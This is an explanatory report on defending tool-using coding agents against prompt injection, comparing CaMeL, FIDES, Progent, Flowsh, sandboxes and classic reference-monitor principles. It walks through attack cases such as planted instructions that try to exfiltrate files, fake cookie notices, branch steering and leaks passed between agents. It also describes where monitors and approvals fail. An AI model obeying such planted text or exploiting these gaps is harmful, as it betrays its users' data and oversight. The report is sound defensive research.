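Refusal works best when the forbidden actions are few and easy to define. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, placed a simple gate between three coding agents and a simulated web service, with the agents' approval prompts turned off. The agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked all of them. In runs without the gate, such requests reached the service 7 times out of 45. Blocking these requests was much easier than filtering shell commands because Dhuri had built the service and could list every forbidden address.

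Hermes applies a similar idea to the shell. It blocks twelve patterns of commands that an agent should almost never run, such as wiping a disk or shutting down the computer, even when the user has turned off approvals. An attacker could look for another way to wipe the disk. But when someone runs the agent directly on a laptop with every prompt turned off, these patterns may be the only thing that stops an ordinary mistake.

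## 2025 and 2026: designs that track where data came from

A command filter checks an action's text, and an automated reviewer checks whether the action fits what the user wanted. Since 2025, researchers have developed another approach that tracks where the action came from. Under this approach, text from a web page, an email or a downloaded file is allowed to supply data, such as an address or a price, but not to determine what the agent does.

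An ordinary agent can't enforce this rule, because its model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Liu and colleagues expect filters to remain fragile until coding assistants have such a boundary.

In 2023, Simon Willison, who had named prompt injection the year before, proposed that a model with tools should never read untrusted text, and that a second model without tools should read it instead. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, turned this idea into a working system. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* as an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

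### A program written in advance

CaMeL consists of a planning model, a quarantined model and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. Suppose Ana asks the agent to send her price list to a supplier called Bob, whose address is in the notes from Monday's meeting. The planning model sees Ana's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

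```
notes = read_file("monday-notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
prices = read_file("price-list")
send_email(to=address, attachment=prices)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the notes without showing them to the planning model. On the second line, it passes the notes to the quarantined model, which can only return a piece of data, in this case an email address. The interpreter stores the address, opens the price list and sends the email.

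Suppose someone adds a line to the notes telling any AI assistant to send Ana's salaries file to a stranger. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this line also chooses the next action. In CaMeL, only the quarantined model reads it, and the program has already been written by then.

| Step | What a planted instruction in the notes can change |
|---|---|
| Open the notes | Nothing |
| Find Bob's address | The address that the quarantined model returns |
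| Open the price list | Nothing |
| Send the email | The recipient, but not the attachment |

The salaries file is safe because the program never opens it. The price list could still go to the attacker if a different note made the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's.

### What the policy checks

To deal with false data, the interpreter attaches a record called a capability to every value in the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a capability records where the value came from and who may read it. In Ana's program, the address has a capability showing that it came from the notes.

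Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their capabilities, and then allows or denies the call. An email policy might require that the recipient already has permission to read the attachment. If Ana has shared the price list with Bob, the program can send it to Bob's real address but not to the attacker's. If she hasn't, the policy also blocks the legitimate email to Bob.

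In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define control-flow integrity, the guarantee that CaMeL gives even without policies. The choice and order of tool calls must follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Policies add limits on the data that goes into each call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses CaMeL's division of work in a small formal language, so that researchers can reason mathematically about how changing the input affects the output.

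CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, the employee ran the attacker's prompt as their own, so CaMeL's planning model would have included the theft in the program it wrote, and only a policy on the credentials could have stopped it.

### CaMeL on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 harmless tasks in simulated software, of which 40 involve email, calendars and files, 21 involve Slack, 20 involve travel and 16 involve banking. To test security, researchers pair each task with attackers' goals for the same setting and plant instructions in data the agent will read. The benchmark then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

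*SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival system of the same name, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks (30%), while SecureClaw completed 59 (61%). The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, which may have caused it to fail some tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that agents without CaMeL completed between 73% and 89% of the tasks on four of the five models they tested.

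Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in task completion with CaMeL in earlier AgentDojo tests as comparatively modest. They ran their own tests on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

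CaMeL fails some tasks because its planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any output. An ordinary agent can look at a list of hotels and work out how to read it. For CaMeL, the researchers first had to describe the exact format of every tool's results, although a developer needs to do this only once per tool.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each model, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although a better-worded attack might succeed. In a single-agent system running CaMeL, better wording wouldn't help an attacker change the plan, because the planning model never reads the attack.

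### FIDES and labels

Many tasks don't fit a program written in advance because the next step depends on what the agent finds. If Ana asks the agent to do the jobs on her to-do list, the planning model can't write a program for jobs it hasn't read.

Microsoft's FIDES, introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), chooses one step at a time, like an ordinary agent. It attaches a label to every piece of data, showing whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label. If t is true for trusted data and R is the set of permitted readers, then

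(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t₁ and t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂).

For example, if Ana, Bob and Cara may read one document, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread or have a quarantined model summarise it. It can also open the variable, but FIDES then treats the whole conversation as untrusted. FIDES blocks consequential actions, such as payments, that the model chooses in an untrusted conversation. It also blocks sending data to anyone not permitted to read it.

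FIDES can also limit the information that reaches the planning model. Suppose Ana asks the agent to check her email for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. The quarantined model checks for a request and can return only yes or no, which is too little to carry an instruction. If the answer is yes, it extracts the meeting details into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading.

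Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They left out the restricted answers because most of the tasks didn't need them.

| Setting | Tasks completed by an unprotected agent | Same agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
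| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The researchers corrected for cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly. In the corrected results, 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and none succeeded against either agent with policy checks. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because the model could still open a variable and follow the instructions in it.

GPT-4o's trouble with variables caused some of the lost tasks. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. A better model helps less with banking, where many tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Prompt injection also relies on the agent following instructions in what it reads, and the labels can't distinguish a bill that Ana wants paid from a forged one.

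FIDES doesn't stop indirect leaks either. If the agent sends a message only when a private file contains a certain word, anyone who sees the message can learn that the file contains that word. To prevent this, FIDES would have to ban almost every outgoing action after the agent had read private data, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in May 2026 as part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents.

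### Who writes the rules

Someone has to decide which data to trust and what each tool may do with it. For their AgentDojo test, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no list of future attacks, so it may trust data that carries one, or distrust so much data that the agent can't do its job.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each task. It compares the name and arguments of each tool call with a list of permitted calls and blocks any call not on the list, without tracking where data came from.

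In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the jobs in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The email lists two jobs, summarising the user's recent emails and posting the summary on Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow both. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this instruction fools the model, the model may propose a rule that allows the agent to send email.

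Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to check whether new rules allow any calls that the old rules did not. A change that only removes permissions takes effect automatically, while one that adds permissions needs approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval.

Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers approved every added permission automatically. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. In the *SecureClaw* test, Progent completed 59 harmless tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded against it.

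*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people find hard to write by hand. It also warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead the model to relax the rules. The solver detects such a change, but the protection then depends on whoever approves it, and users rarely refuse. Progent also can't prevent harm done through a permitted call. In the example, the final rules specify who receives the Slack message but not what it contains.

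CaMeLoT, a 2026 extension of CaMeL, checks a program against the rules before the program starts. It converts the program into a simplified model of every path it could take, then uses standard verification software to look for a path that breaks a rule. If a rule forbids sending email to an address from an untrusted source, CaMeLoT would reject Ana's program before it opens the notes. CaMeLoT would then report the problem to the planning model, which could try a different program.

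CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so it might detect the missing approval only at the end of a long investigation. A language model can translate a rule from English into CaMeLoT's notation, but somebody still has to decide on the rule. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified treatment of loops may block some safe programs.

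### Agents that do less

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs and ensuring that, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that apply this principle to varying degrees.

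| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer | Get a document into the wrong category |
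| Dual LLM | One model acts, and another reads untrusted text | Change the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

The third design suits an agent that collects this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file classified as an invoice, but can't use it to make the agent open other files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine ten applications, and they match the software engineering agent with only one design, the dual LLM.

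Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent. An email assistant, for example, could read messages only from trusted senders, work without access to the private inbox, or get the user's approval before sending anything.

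A typical coding agent has all three properties, because it reads other people's code, can often reach the programmer's keys and runs commands. Meta's example coding agent avoids untrusted input by accepting only material from approved authors. This could work for a company's internal code, but not for an agent that regularly searches the web. Meta also allows an agent to switch which properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal systems.

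The rule is easy to apply, but it is weakest for tasks that need all three properties, where it usually relies on human approval. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule also isn't meant to prevent an agent's own mistakes.

### When the data is false

None of these designs can verify that data is true. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss. Although a planted calendar entry can't make the agent contact anyone else, it can completely change the message the boss receives.

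False data can also influence which actions the agent takes if the program contains alternatives. For example, a program might tell a client about a delay if the project notes mention one, so a false note would trigger the message. Researchers call this branch steering. The attacker can trigger only actions already in the program, so a false note can't cause a payment unless the program includes a line that makes one.

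This limit is less reassuring for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write alternatives for whatever might appear. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo. The system still kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

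Many of these programs include a step for closing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement, which could send the agent to an attacker's website while it still followed its program. A policy is hard to write here because the same click could close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and having a second model check each click. Both checks make the attack harder, but neither gives a guarantee, and the researchers designed attacks against the weaknesses of each.

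### Instructions that pass between agents

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent delegates work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent used one agent to query a database and another to send messages. Each ran CaMeL with no policies set. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

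The first two agents treated the planted text as data and kept to their programs. The coordinating agent then inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated this request as its user's instruction, so its planning model trusted the planted text and added a line that emailed the data to the attacker. The 0.2% of attacks that succeeded on the multi-agent AgentDojo tests all worked this way.

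The researchers also proved that, under mild assumptions about which requests users can make, any such group of agents with an untrusted data source fails to guarantee control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it individually.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool, so agents must pass that data in the variables, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read. In the multi-agent AgentDojo tests, multi-CaMeL stopped all the attacks. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

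### A command line that tracks what it reads

Researchers tested CaMeL and FIDES on tools with fairly clear effects, such as sending an email. But a coding agent does much of its work through a command line. A policy can't usefully describe everything that "run a command" might do. A cautious system could treat every command's output as both private and untrusted, but then it would have to interrupt the user constantly.

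Microsoft has described prototypes that add information-flow control to GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a project from Microsoft's Azure Research and other institutions, monitors what each shell command reads as it runs, then checks the command's effects before they reach the user's files or the internet.

Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox. A monitor in the Linux kernel records the files that the command opens, and a proxy records the sites it contacts. Flowsh then combines their labels much as FIDES does:

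label of the command = label of the agent's conversation ⊔ labels of any variables in the command ⊔ labels of the files it read ⊔ labels of the sites it contacted.

The command's file changes go into a temporary layer. When the command finishes, Flowsh applies them if the label permits. Otherwise, the user approves or rejects them as a group, because applying only some could leave the project inconsistent. Flowsh can't take back a network request, so the proxy checks each one before sending it. If the proxy blocks a request, the agent can ask for approval to try again.

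Flowsh stores labels with the files, so a file from an untrusted website remains untrusted in later sessions. Commands can't change the labels.

Suppose an agent is comparing a confidential design with published research, and one of the papers contains instructions to install a program and run it on the design. The agent has read an untrusted paper, so Flowsh requires approval before the installation can change a protected folder. If the program then reads the design and tries to contact the attacker's server, the proxy blocks the request. Disguising the command wouldn't help, because Flowsh's decisions don't depend on the command's text.

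Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and research tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, running each task three times. In the attacks, they assumed the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after it read the planted text. The results below are without any approvals. The "standard" sandbox had settings based on Claude Code's, and "basic tracking" treated every command's output as private and untrusted.

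| Defence | Office and research tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 48 of 51 (94%) | 208 of 267 (78%) | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 39 of 51 (76%) | 173 of 267 (65%) | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 24 of 51 (47%) | 6 of 267 (2%) | 0 of 39 |
| Basic tracking | 18 of 51 (35%) | 57 of 267 (21%) | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 30 of 51 (59%) | 165 of 267 (62%) | 0 of 40 |

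Flowsh completed the most tasks of the three defences that stopped every attack. The standard sandbox completed more but let three attacks through, all of them runs of one scenario in which the agent wrote a file of tasks for a code editor to run. Pillar Security had found a similar flaw in Antigravity. Someone could protect that file and keep the sandbox's advantage in completed tasks, but only after learning that the file was dangerous.

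Flowsh failed mostly on tasks that involved both private and untrusted data. Without approvals, it completed only 6 of the 27 runs of these tasks, but all 24 runs of the office and research tasks in which the data was entirely trusted or entirely public. Under Meta's rule, an agent that handles both private and untrusted data should not act on the outside world without supervision.

With an ideal approver, who rejected every attack and allowed everything else, Flowsh completed 88% of the office and research tasks and 68% of those in Terminal-Bench. It made 1.2 approval requests per completed task in the first set and 0.4 in the second, compared with 6.7 and 9.7 for the permissive sandbox. The sandbox's figures are high because the researchers counted a request for every action whose safety the sandbox couldn't guarantee. Real products request approval much less often.

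Some of Flowsh's interruptions are still unnecessary because it assumes that any file a command opens influenced everything the command did. It also gives all data from one site the same label, although a site like GitHub carries material from millions of people. Commands took 0.4 to 1 second with Flowsh, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the permissive sandbox, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer. In the test with an approver, another 21 Terminal-Bench runs failed because Flowsh stops every background program when a command ends, including servers that the task needed.

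The policy in these tests also let the agent send private data anywhere if it had read only trusted material, on the assumption that the user wanted the data sent, so it wouldn't stop a model from leaking a file by mistake. Users can choose a stricter policy, but they will then get more approval requests.

Flowsh could make those requests easier to judge. In 39 of 45 attacks, the first request the approver received was for the attack itself, so no earlier prompts had worn down their attention. The request can also show which protected files would change or where private data would go. But the approver in the test never made a mistake, and Kim and colleagues have not yet tested whether this information helps real people decide better.

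## What containment of a tool-using agent requires

The problem of running untrusted programs on a shared computer is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machines. Earlier defences had mostly kept outsiders away, but Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed the attacker was a legitimate user who could write and run any program. An agent that follows a planted instruction is in a similar position, because it is already on the computer and has its user's permissions.

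Anderson found that commercial operating systems failed against a malicious user because their designers had expected only accidents. Adding protections piece by piece "inevitably leads to exploitable flaws", since nobody can tell whether every part that needs a check has one. Break-in tests could not show that a system was secure either, because if the testers failed to get in, its security was still unknown.

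### The reference monitor

Anderson proposed checking every access against a list of permissions. Users and running programs are subjects, and the files, programs and devices they use are objects. An access matrix lists what each subject may do to each object. If A(s, o) is the set of actions that subject s may take on object o, the computer lets s perform action r on o only when

r ∈ A(s, o).

If the entry for an agent and a salaries file is empty, the agent can't read or change the file, whatever command it uses.

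Anderson called this idea a reference monitor. The hardware and software that carry out the check must meet three requirements:

- Other programs can't tamper with it.
- It runs on every access.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson counted any program that skips the check as part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The same applies to every exception to an agent's sandbox. A user who lets Docker run outside Claude Code's sandbox relies on Docker to be as trustworthy as the sandbox, but Docker is far too large to verify completely.

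One of Anderson's examples was a Honeywell computer whose hardware restricted each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write data, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran without that restriction. The operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had broken into it several times. The symbolic link flaw in Claude Code was similar, because a sandboxed command could cause the file tools, which ran outside the sandbox, to write to places the command itself couldn't.

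The size requirement is the hardest for modern sandboxes to meet. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, and the flaw Yibelo's team found in 2026 was in its networking code.

### Eight design principles

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) listed eight principles for designing protections. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so the principles were meant to make flaws fewer and less serious. Saltzer and Schroeder described them as warnings rather than absolute rules.

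| Principle | What the designer should do | Example with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection small and simple | Anthropic's own additions failed more often than the standard sandboxes they surrounded |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless somebody has permitted it | A denylist does the opposite |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | A rule on the agent's file tools may not cover its shell |
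| Open design | Assume that attackers know the design | Many teams publish their denylists with their code |
| Separation of privilege | Require two independent approvals | An agent can propose a change that only a person can accept |
| Least privilege | Give each program only the access its job needs | An agent fixing a shop's website rarely needs the real customer records |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users | A flaw in Vercel's host computers could expose more than one customer |
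| Psychological acceptability | Make the protection easy to use correctly | Frequent prompts teach people to approve without reading |

The argument for refusing by default is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually blocks something legitimate, and the user complains, whereas a faulty rule that forbids access lets something through, which people may not notice in normal use.

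Complete mediation also applies to saved decisions. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because permissions can change in the meantime. Docker Sandboxes made this mistake in 2026 when it applied a developer's approval of a kit to later versions of it.

A complete check must also cover changes to permissions. To find out whether a user called O'Hara can read a file, Saltzer and Schroeder also asked whether O'Hara could change who may read it, and then who could change O'Hara's ability to do so. An agent that can't read a private file but can edit its own settings may be able to give itself access.

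They did not count features that only prevent mistakes as security at all, even if such features stop most accidents.

### The protections compared

None of the main protections for agents meets all of these standards.

| Protection | What it satisfies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Directory reset | The harness applies it outside the agent's control | It does not check access to any file |
| Command filter | An allowlist refuses unfamiliar commands by default | It checks a command's text, not what the command does, and a denylist allows anything unfamiliar |
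| Approval prompt | The command waits for a person's decision | People approve almost everything and often can't tell what a command will do |
| Automated reviewer | It judges each action it receives and doesn't get tired | An attacker can fool it, some actions skip it, and nobody can verify a language model completely |
| Sandbox | The operating system checks each file or network request from the programs inside | It doesn't cover tools that run outside, and its rules may allow too much |
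| Provenance tracking | It limits actions according to where their data came from | It depends on correct labels and policies, and can't tell whether permitted data is true |

A sandbox comes closer to a reference monitor than command filters, prompts or reviewers do, because those guardrails mostly screen a request before anyone knows exactly which files or services it will use.

Prompts and reviewers still have a role, because somebody has to decide what goes in the access matrix. Anderson left that decision to an outside authority. When Claude Code's reviewer approves a website for one sandboxed command, it in effect adds an entry that the operating system enforces. If the reviewer is wrong, the command can reach that site but still can't write to protected files. Without the sandbox, the same mistake could expose everything the user can reach.

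Provenance tracking lets an agent's permissions change with what it has read, which a fixed matrix can't do. Saltzer and Schroeder described an early example, a system called ADEPT that gave each new file the highest secrecy classification of the data used to create it. FIDES and Flowsh combine labels in a similar way, but they also track whether the data is trustworthy. For commands that run on a real computer, such tracking still needs a sandbox to enforce its decisions, as in Flowsh.

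### Fixing a bug from a public report

Suppose Ana's web shop is an open-source project on GitHub. Someone opens a public issue reporting that customers can use a discount code twice, and Ana asks an agent to fix the bug. Anyone can open an issue, so this one could contain hidden instructions. Ana should plan as if an attacker will choose every command the agent runs after reading it.

A virtual machine is a reasonable choice here, because it can leave out everything the job doesn't need. Ana could give the agent's programs these permissions:

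| Object | What the agent's programs may do |
|---|---|
| A fresh copy of the shop's code and tests | Read and change |
| Git data, editor settings and settings for automated tests | Read only |
| A test database with invented customers | Read and change |
| Ana's other files, including the salaries | Nothing |
| The internet, after the agent has read the report | Nothing |
| The shop's GitHub account | Nothing |

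The agent should work on a copy of Ana's code from GitHub, not a copy of her project folder. Everything in the GitHub version is already public, whereas her folder may contain a settings file with live passwords. The agent can change the copy freely because Ana still has the original.

The read-only files are ones that could start programs or change what later programs do. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex similarly keeps its own settings and a project's Git data read-only, even when the agent may write to the rest of the project. Saving a change in Git writes to the protected data, so something other than the agent has to do that step.

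The harness can stay outside the virtual machine if all its tools work inside it. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) released prototypes that leave Claude Code, Codex and Pi outside but run their commands in a separate Linux sandbox, with access only to the folders and websites the user allows. Ana would also have to redirect or turn off the harness's own file and web tools, which would otherwise run with her permissions.

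With the harness outside, the programs in the virtual machine don't need a connection to the model's provider, but they still need the shop's software libraries. Ana should install those before the agent reads the report, then cut the machine's network connection for the rest of the session. If the fix requires another library, she can decide whether to add it and start again.

### Credentials and identity

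The agent doesn't need any of Ana's real passwords to fix the discount code. The test database can have a password that works nowhere else. A small program outside the virtual machine can fetch the report before the work begins and submit the finished change to GitHub.

When a task needs an online service, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the real keys to the agent's requests, as Bisi describes in *Docker Sandboxes Kits* (2026). The open-source tool microsandbox gives programs a placeholder credential and substitutes the real one later.

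An agent can't copy a key that is hidden from it, but it may still be able to misuse the key through the proxy. If the proxy adds a key with full access to Ana's GitHub account, a hostile command could delete her projects. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) makes the related point that an agent with too many permissions still has all its keys when it runs in a container. Nono, an open-source sandbox, can give each tool call its own limited permissions instead of one broad set for the whole session.

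The program that submits Ana's change should therefore have a key that works for one branch of one project, expires soon and can't merge anything into the main version. The key should belong to a separate account for the agent, so that the project's history shows its work separately from Ana's. She could then cancel the agent's access without changing her own.

Anthropic already does something similar in Cowork, where each virtual machine gets a limited key that can be revoked separately from the user's. The company has not decided whether agents in general should have their own identities or act as extensions of their users, and expects the answer may be a mixture. NIST, the US standards agency, has a project on agent identity and authorisation.

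### Running and reviewing the fix

The agent can run the shop's tests any number of times inside the virtual machine, but the danger increases when its files leave that machine. The program that collects them is part of the security mechanism, so it should be short enough to read in full. It should reject changes to the read-only files and any links that lead outside the project. It should then apply the remaining changes to a clean copy of the project before using Git, so that Git doesn't run scripts from the agent's folder.

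GitHub may then run the project's tests automatically, and some projects give those tests access to passwords for publishing new versions. Ana should turn off that access for the agent's branch, or make the tests wait until she has reviewed the change. She should first read the change as text on GitHub, because opening the agent's folder in a code editor could start programs.

Developers can easily skip this review when the result appears to work. One developer admitted on Docker's blog that they would not have noticed if an agent had rewritten a Git script or the settings for automated tests, because they were checking the agent's results rather than each file change.

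Ana could also watch the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt more often. It expects such supervision to get harder as agents write more complicated commands and work in groups. In Ana's arrangement, the agent can work without interruption and she makes one important decision at the end. An automated reviewer could help her find suspicious code, but it shouldn't have permission to merge the change.

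After the task, Ana should delete the virtual machine and any notes the agent saved for later sessions. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in an agent's memory can load every time the agent starts.

### Harm that is still possible

The greatest remaining risk is the fix itself. An attacker could get the agent to add a subtle flaw to the shop's payment code, and Ana might miss it. Even a report with no obvious attack might falsely describe a necessary security check as a bug, and the agent could remove the check while following Ana's request exactly. Once she publishes the change, the sandbox no longer limits what the code can do.

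The change can also leak information. Everyone can read a public project, so anything the agent copies into the code may become public. This doesn't matter here, because the virtual machine contains only public code and invented customer data. In a private project, the agent could hide confidential text in a change that later goes to someone who shouldn't have it.

A flaw in the virtual machine or the host computer could let a program escape. The agent could also waste computing time and model fees, so Ana should set limits on both.

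Some bugs appear only with real customer data. To find one, the agent would have to read private records as well as an untrusted report. It could still work without a connection, but its change would need a much closer review because the change could contain customers' details. Ana could reduce the risk by giving the agent only the few records that trigger the bug, with the names and addresses replaced.

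The same arrangement would probably have prevented the theft in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, because the agent would have had no cloud credentials to steal.

### What isolation costs

Isolation takes some work to set up. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox requires Linux users to install two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu also need a change to their security settings. Ana's arrangement would take longer, because she would have to build the test database and write the program that collects the agent's changes. That work may be excessive for one small bug, but she could reuse most of the setup for the next one.

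Some tools don't work in a sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox can't run Docker or Watchman, a program that detects file changes. In Windows Subsystem for Linux, sandboxed commands can't start Windows programs. Users can exempt a tool from the sandbox, but Anthropic recommends a narrower exception where possible. If a tool only needs to write to one extra folder, for example, the user can allow that folder and keep the tool in the sandbox.

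Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox reduces speed only minimally, though a virtual machine takes longer to start. Strict limits can hinder the agent much more by preventing it from finishing its task, as the strictest sandbox in the Flowsh tests often did.

Running an agent in a virtual machine also hides its activity from security staff, and logs only partly solve this. Anthropic points out that if an attacker tricks an agent into sending data through a permitted service, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. Saltzer and Schroeder had similar doubts about relying on records, since a break-in may leave no physical damage and a clever attacker can remove the traces. Keeping logs outside the agent's environment makes them harder to alter, but staff could still mistake a disguised theft for a legitimate request.

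For monitoring and governance, Anthropic refers organisations to guidance on adopting agents from six national cyber agencies, led by Australia's.

### What products offered in late 2026

Isolation was available for most well-known coding agents by late 2026, but many did not include it. Barbaste and colleagues compared the July releases of eleven agents.

| Isolation | Agents |
|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox that uses the operating system | Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code |
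| Containers or other environments that the user can choose | OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent and Hermes |
| None built in | Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw |

Size did not explain the differences. Hermes and OpenCode are among the largest programs in the study, but neither has its own operating-system sandbox. Hermes can run commands in a container or on another machine, but it does not isolate commands it runs directly on the user's computer. Pi lets users add a sandbox through an extension.

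Gemini CLI also removes likely credentials from environment variables before it runs a command. It looks for names containing words such as "token" or "secret", checks a list of known names, and searches for values that look like GitHub keys. A password stored under an unusual name could remain.

By October, GitHub Copilot had a built-in sandbox too, according to *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026), but the defaults differed considerably. OpenAI turns on Codex's sandbox by default, blocks network access and usually limits the agent to the current project. Users can also make files such as those containing local passwords unreadable while letting the agent change the rest of the project.

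According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code starts in auto mode but with its sandbox off. New users therefore get an automated reviewer, but not the limits that the operating system would enforce in a sandbox. This default is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one". In the July 2026 test, Anthropic's models resisted prompt injection better than OpenAI's. That resistance makes the missing sandbox less dangerous, but it doesn't limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

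Some parts of Claude Code run outside its sandbox even when the sandbox is on, but users can put similar limits on some of them. For example, Anthropic's sandbox software can run an MCP server inside a sandbox, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes a Codex command that can do the same.

Users can also add a separate sandbox around an agent. One such sandbox, Nono, applies limits that last until the program ends. Another, NVIDIA's OpenShell, works with Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw. According to NVIDIA, it blocks every outgoing connection not listed in its settings. *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (Geiger, 2026) recommends combining OpenShell with Red Hat's sandboxed containers because no single technology covers every threat. The article promotes Red Hat's product, but the advice is sensible because strong isolation from the host computer does not by itself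 limit what an agent can do with an online account.

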